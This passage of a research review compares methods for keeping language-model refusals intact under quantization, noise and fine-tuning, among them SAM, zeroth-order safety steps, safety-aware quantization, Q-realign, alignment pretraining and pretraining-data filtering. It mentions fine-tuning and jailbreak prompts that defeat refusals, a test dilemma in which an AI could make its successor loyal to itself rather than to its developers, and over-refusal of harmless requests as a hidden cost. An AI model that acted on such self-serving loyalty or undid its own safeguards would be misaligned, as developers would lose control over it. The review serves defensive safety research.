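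In a larger test, they took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and used SAM only for the last 50 billion. This model lost 40% less of its benchmark performance after 4-bit rounding than a model that finished with standard training. It also lost 22% to 35% less after fine-tuning on two maths datasets and a general instruction dataset, but SAM brought no improvement when the model was fine-tuned on music texts.

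SAM calculates two gradients per step instead of one, so using it throughout pretraining roughly doubles the computation. Using it for only the last tenth adds about 10%. Developers can get some of the benefit without extra computation by using a higher learning rate or by shortening the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls. In the 60-million-weight models, error before fine-tuning was lowest when this phase took up 20% of training, but the models resisted forgetting best when it took up 5%.

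All these results concern general ability. They don't show that refusal would benefit, because SAM made pretrained behaviour more robust, and that behaviour includes continuing harmful text.

### Rehearsing refusal with noisy weights

Unlike ordinary post-training, a method that Liu and colleagues tested on refusal scores damaged copies of the model. After the 100 extra steps of safety training, they gave Llama-3-8B a short round of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights by measuring the loss at nearby points. At each step it draws a random direction v and estimates the gradient as

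[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

where f is the loss on the safety examples and β sets the size of the noise. For a single weight with v = 1 and β = 0.1, losses of 0.56 above and 0.50 below give an estimate of 0.3, so training lowers the weight. Every measurement uses a noisy copy, so over many steps the method reduces the average loss of such copies and not the loss at the exact weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step of this kind reduces the average harm from noise if the earlier training has fully converged. A hundred steps may not get that far, so the experiments matter more. They tried the method on all layers and also on only the layers where damage weakened refusal most. A classifier then counted harmful replies:

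| Damage | Compliance before the method | After, all layers | After, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Strong noise in weights | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in activations | 15.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% |

The all-layers version trained only on noise in the weights, yet that is the one kind of damage it did not help against. It helped slightly against rounding and noise in activations. If the method had merely moved the fragility, robustness to both should have fallen. Rounding is a less independent test of the selected-layers version, because Liu and colleagues chose its layers partly by rounding each one and measuring the effect on safety.

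Most of the gains are small, and in a test with 300 requests, one percentage point is only three replies. Results on other measures also differ in places. For example, when both weights and activations used 4 bits, the all-layers version raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 31.7% to 33.3%.

In a better-controlled comparison, the last ten steps of a 110-step safety training run were zeroth-order steps. Under every kind of damage, average compliance was lower than after 110 ordinary steps, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. The method added 152 seconds to about 19 minutes of safety training.

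Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the sturdier models afterwards, and fine-tuning is where hidden fragility would be most likely to remain. One bad direction among billions barely changes an average over random noise, so training on that average could leave the model fragile in such directions.

### Rounding with refusal in mind

Developers can also leave the model's training alone and change how they compress it. Many quantizers first multiply a layer's weights by a matrix and the incoming activations by its inverse. The two operations cancel at full precision, but they change the rounding errors that quantization introduces. Developers can therefore choose the matrix that makes those errors least harmful, usually by keeping the outputs as close as possible to the original model's.

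Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second goal. Their quantizer pulls the compressed model toward the chat model and pushes it away from the base model. For example, the base model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, while the chat model gives it 0.01. Post-training lowered this probability, so the quantizer heavily penalizes errors that move it back toward 0.6. The pull uses the chat model's 500 most probable tokens, and the push uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no harmful requests.

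The Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 50.3% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behaviour, and the chat model scored 62.6%. Quantizing the chat model to 4-bit weights and activations lowered its score to 57.5% with the best competing method and to 60.1% with the contrastive method, about half the loss. The contrastive method's advantage was smaller in Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points).

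The Llama-3.1 result probably overstates the benefit, because Wee and colleagues compared several strengths of the push on the same test. The best strength scored 60.1%, while the next weaker and next stronger settings scored 58.1% and 59.0%. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of refusal, as Kharinaev and colleagues found. The contrastive method also did best in a more relevant comparison, which tested Qwen2-7B with prompts designed to get past refusals.

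*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. For each layer of the original chat model, a simple classifier learns a boundary between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. The quantizer then adjusts how it scales and clips the fine-tuned model's weights. These adjustments keep the activations for harmless requests close to what they were and push those for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model refused.

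Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions after replacing a tenth of them with malicious examples. They then repaired the model, and its score for harmful replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 44.2 to 8.7. The repair took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning.

Neither study shows that its method makes refusal more robust in general. Wee and colleagues fitted and tested their models in the same 4-bit format. Tan and colleagues tested the repaired models without damaging them again. If an owner later fine-tuned such a model or compressed it in another way, its refusals might survive or might be more fragile than before.

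### Safe behaviour learned in pretraining

If refusal is fragile because models learn it late and from little data, developers could start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced dilemmas and chose well. The models then had to choose between two actions in thousands of similar imagined dilemmas. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own goals.

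The base model picked the harmful action 45% of the time without these documents and 9% with them. On questions that no document had been written to match, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. All models then received the same post-training. When a system prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

The advantage also persisted through further training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the rates for models without the documents also held steady, so this training would not have revealed a difference in robustness. In a harder test, training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made every version broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against this.

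Training a behaviour in early might make it sturdier by spreading it over more of the network. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate after post-training was 13.2% when the documents were added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many were added at the very end. Timing therefore mattered little for undamaged models, though the models might still have responded differently to damage.

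In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested models after further training. They began removing and rephrasing harmful text either at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. Under standard settings, one of the two later starts often produced the most robust model, and the advantage was clearest after fine-tuning on harmless data. The earliest start separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly in the model's activations, so cleaner separation evidently does not guarantee more robust behaviour. Neither study counted how many parts of the network the behaviour depended on.

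### Knowledge the model never acquired

A model only needs to refuse if it could give a harmful answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of several models with 6.9 billion weights. A list of terms flagged about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter discarded all of them, while another used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

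The filtered models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as long as existing post-training defences lasted. They still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material. In terms of canalization, the filtered models had no hidden variation to release.

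Models trained on filtered data could still answer questions about dangerous biology if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The unfiltered model could do the same, so this weakness was not a side effect of filtering. Circuit breaking blocked such answers and so complemented filtering. But fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

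Filtering pretraining data does not seem to make refusal harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had pretrained without toxic text, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not a general willingness to comply. Filtering also removes knowledge with legitimate uses, so it can't be evidence that a model could become more robust without losing any abilities.

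### Compared with the cautious forester

The risk-averse forester whom Newman and colleagues described gave up 0.4% to 1.8% of the average yield to avoid the largest fires. The corresponding sacrifices in language models, measured as relative changes in benchmark scores, are mostly of a similar size:

| Method | Compared with | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| SAM at the end of pretraining | Standard ending | −0.7% |
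| Zeroth-order steps, selected layers | Same model before them | No loss |
| Contrastive rounding | Best competing 4-bit method | +0.3% to −1.9% |
| Q-realign | Fine-tuned model before repair | −1.1% to −3.4% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Same pretraining without them | −4% to −8% |
| Filtering dangerous biology | Unfiltered pretraining | No loss seen outside biology |

The largest loss is also uncertain. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so *Alignment Pretraining* could not measure how much scores would vary between identical runs.

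The main evaluations of the zeroth-order method, contrastive rounding and Q-realign count harmful replies and measure general ability, but they don't count refusals of harmless requests. A method that makes the model more cautious about everything could therefore appear to have almost no downside. This concern applies most to Q-realign, which deliberately pushes some activations toward the region where the model refuses.

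For general ability, the SAM results are hard to reconcile with a strict law of conserved fragility like Bode's integral. SAM made models more robust to rounding, noise and most kinds of fine-tuning, and no published test found a kind of damage to which it made them more vulnerable. It could have made them more vulnerable to something Watts and colleagues didn't test, such as pruning. But a large gain for a small sacrifice is also normal near a smooth optimum.

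The evidence against such a law is weaker for refusal. The zeroth-order method transferred to new kinds of damage with no measured loss of ability, but its gains were only a few points and may not extend to later fine-tuning.

### Leading models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion weights, and *Alignment Pretraining* describes its models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in use. SAM's advantage was greater at 60 and 150 million weights than at 20 million, but three very small sizes are a poor basis for predicting its effect in models thousands of times larger.

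SAM helped most in models pretrained on thousands of tokens per weight, where ordinary training had left the most fragility. Large models are often trained on far fewer tokens per weight. At 400 tokens per weight, SAM still reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding by 42%, but that damage was already small. Rounding raised the prediction error by 0.14 without SAM and by 0.08 with it.

Leading models also go through much more reinforcement learning than the models in these studies. *Alignment Pretraining* used none, and Watts and colleagues tested neither reinforcement learning nor preference optimization. Heavy post-training could reduce the flatness or undo the early lessons, or it could build on them.

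Some leading developers may already use such methods. O'Brien and colleagues note that several have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data but haven't given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filtering made those models more robust.

Researchers could settle part of the question without a leading developer's budget. Training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch cost about $35,000, and adding SAM to the end of an existing model's pretraining should cost much less. They could give a SAM model and an ordinary one the same safety training, then compare how many refusals each loses to rounding, pruning and harmless fine-tuning. They would also need to measure how often each refuses harmless requests.
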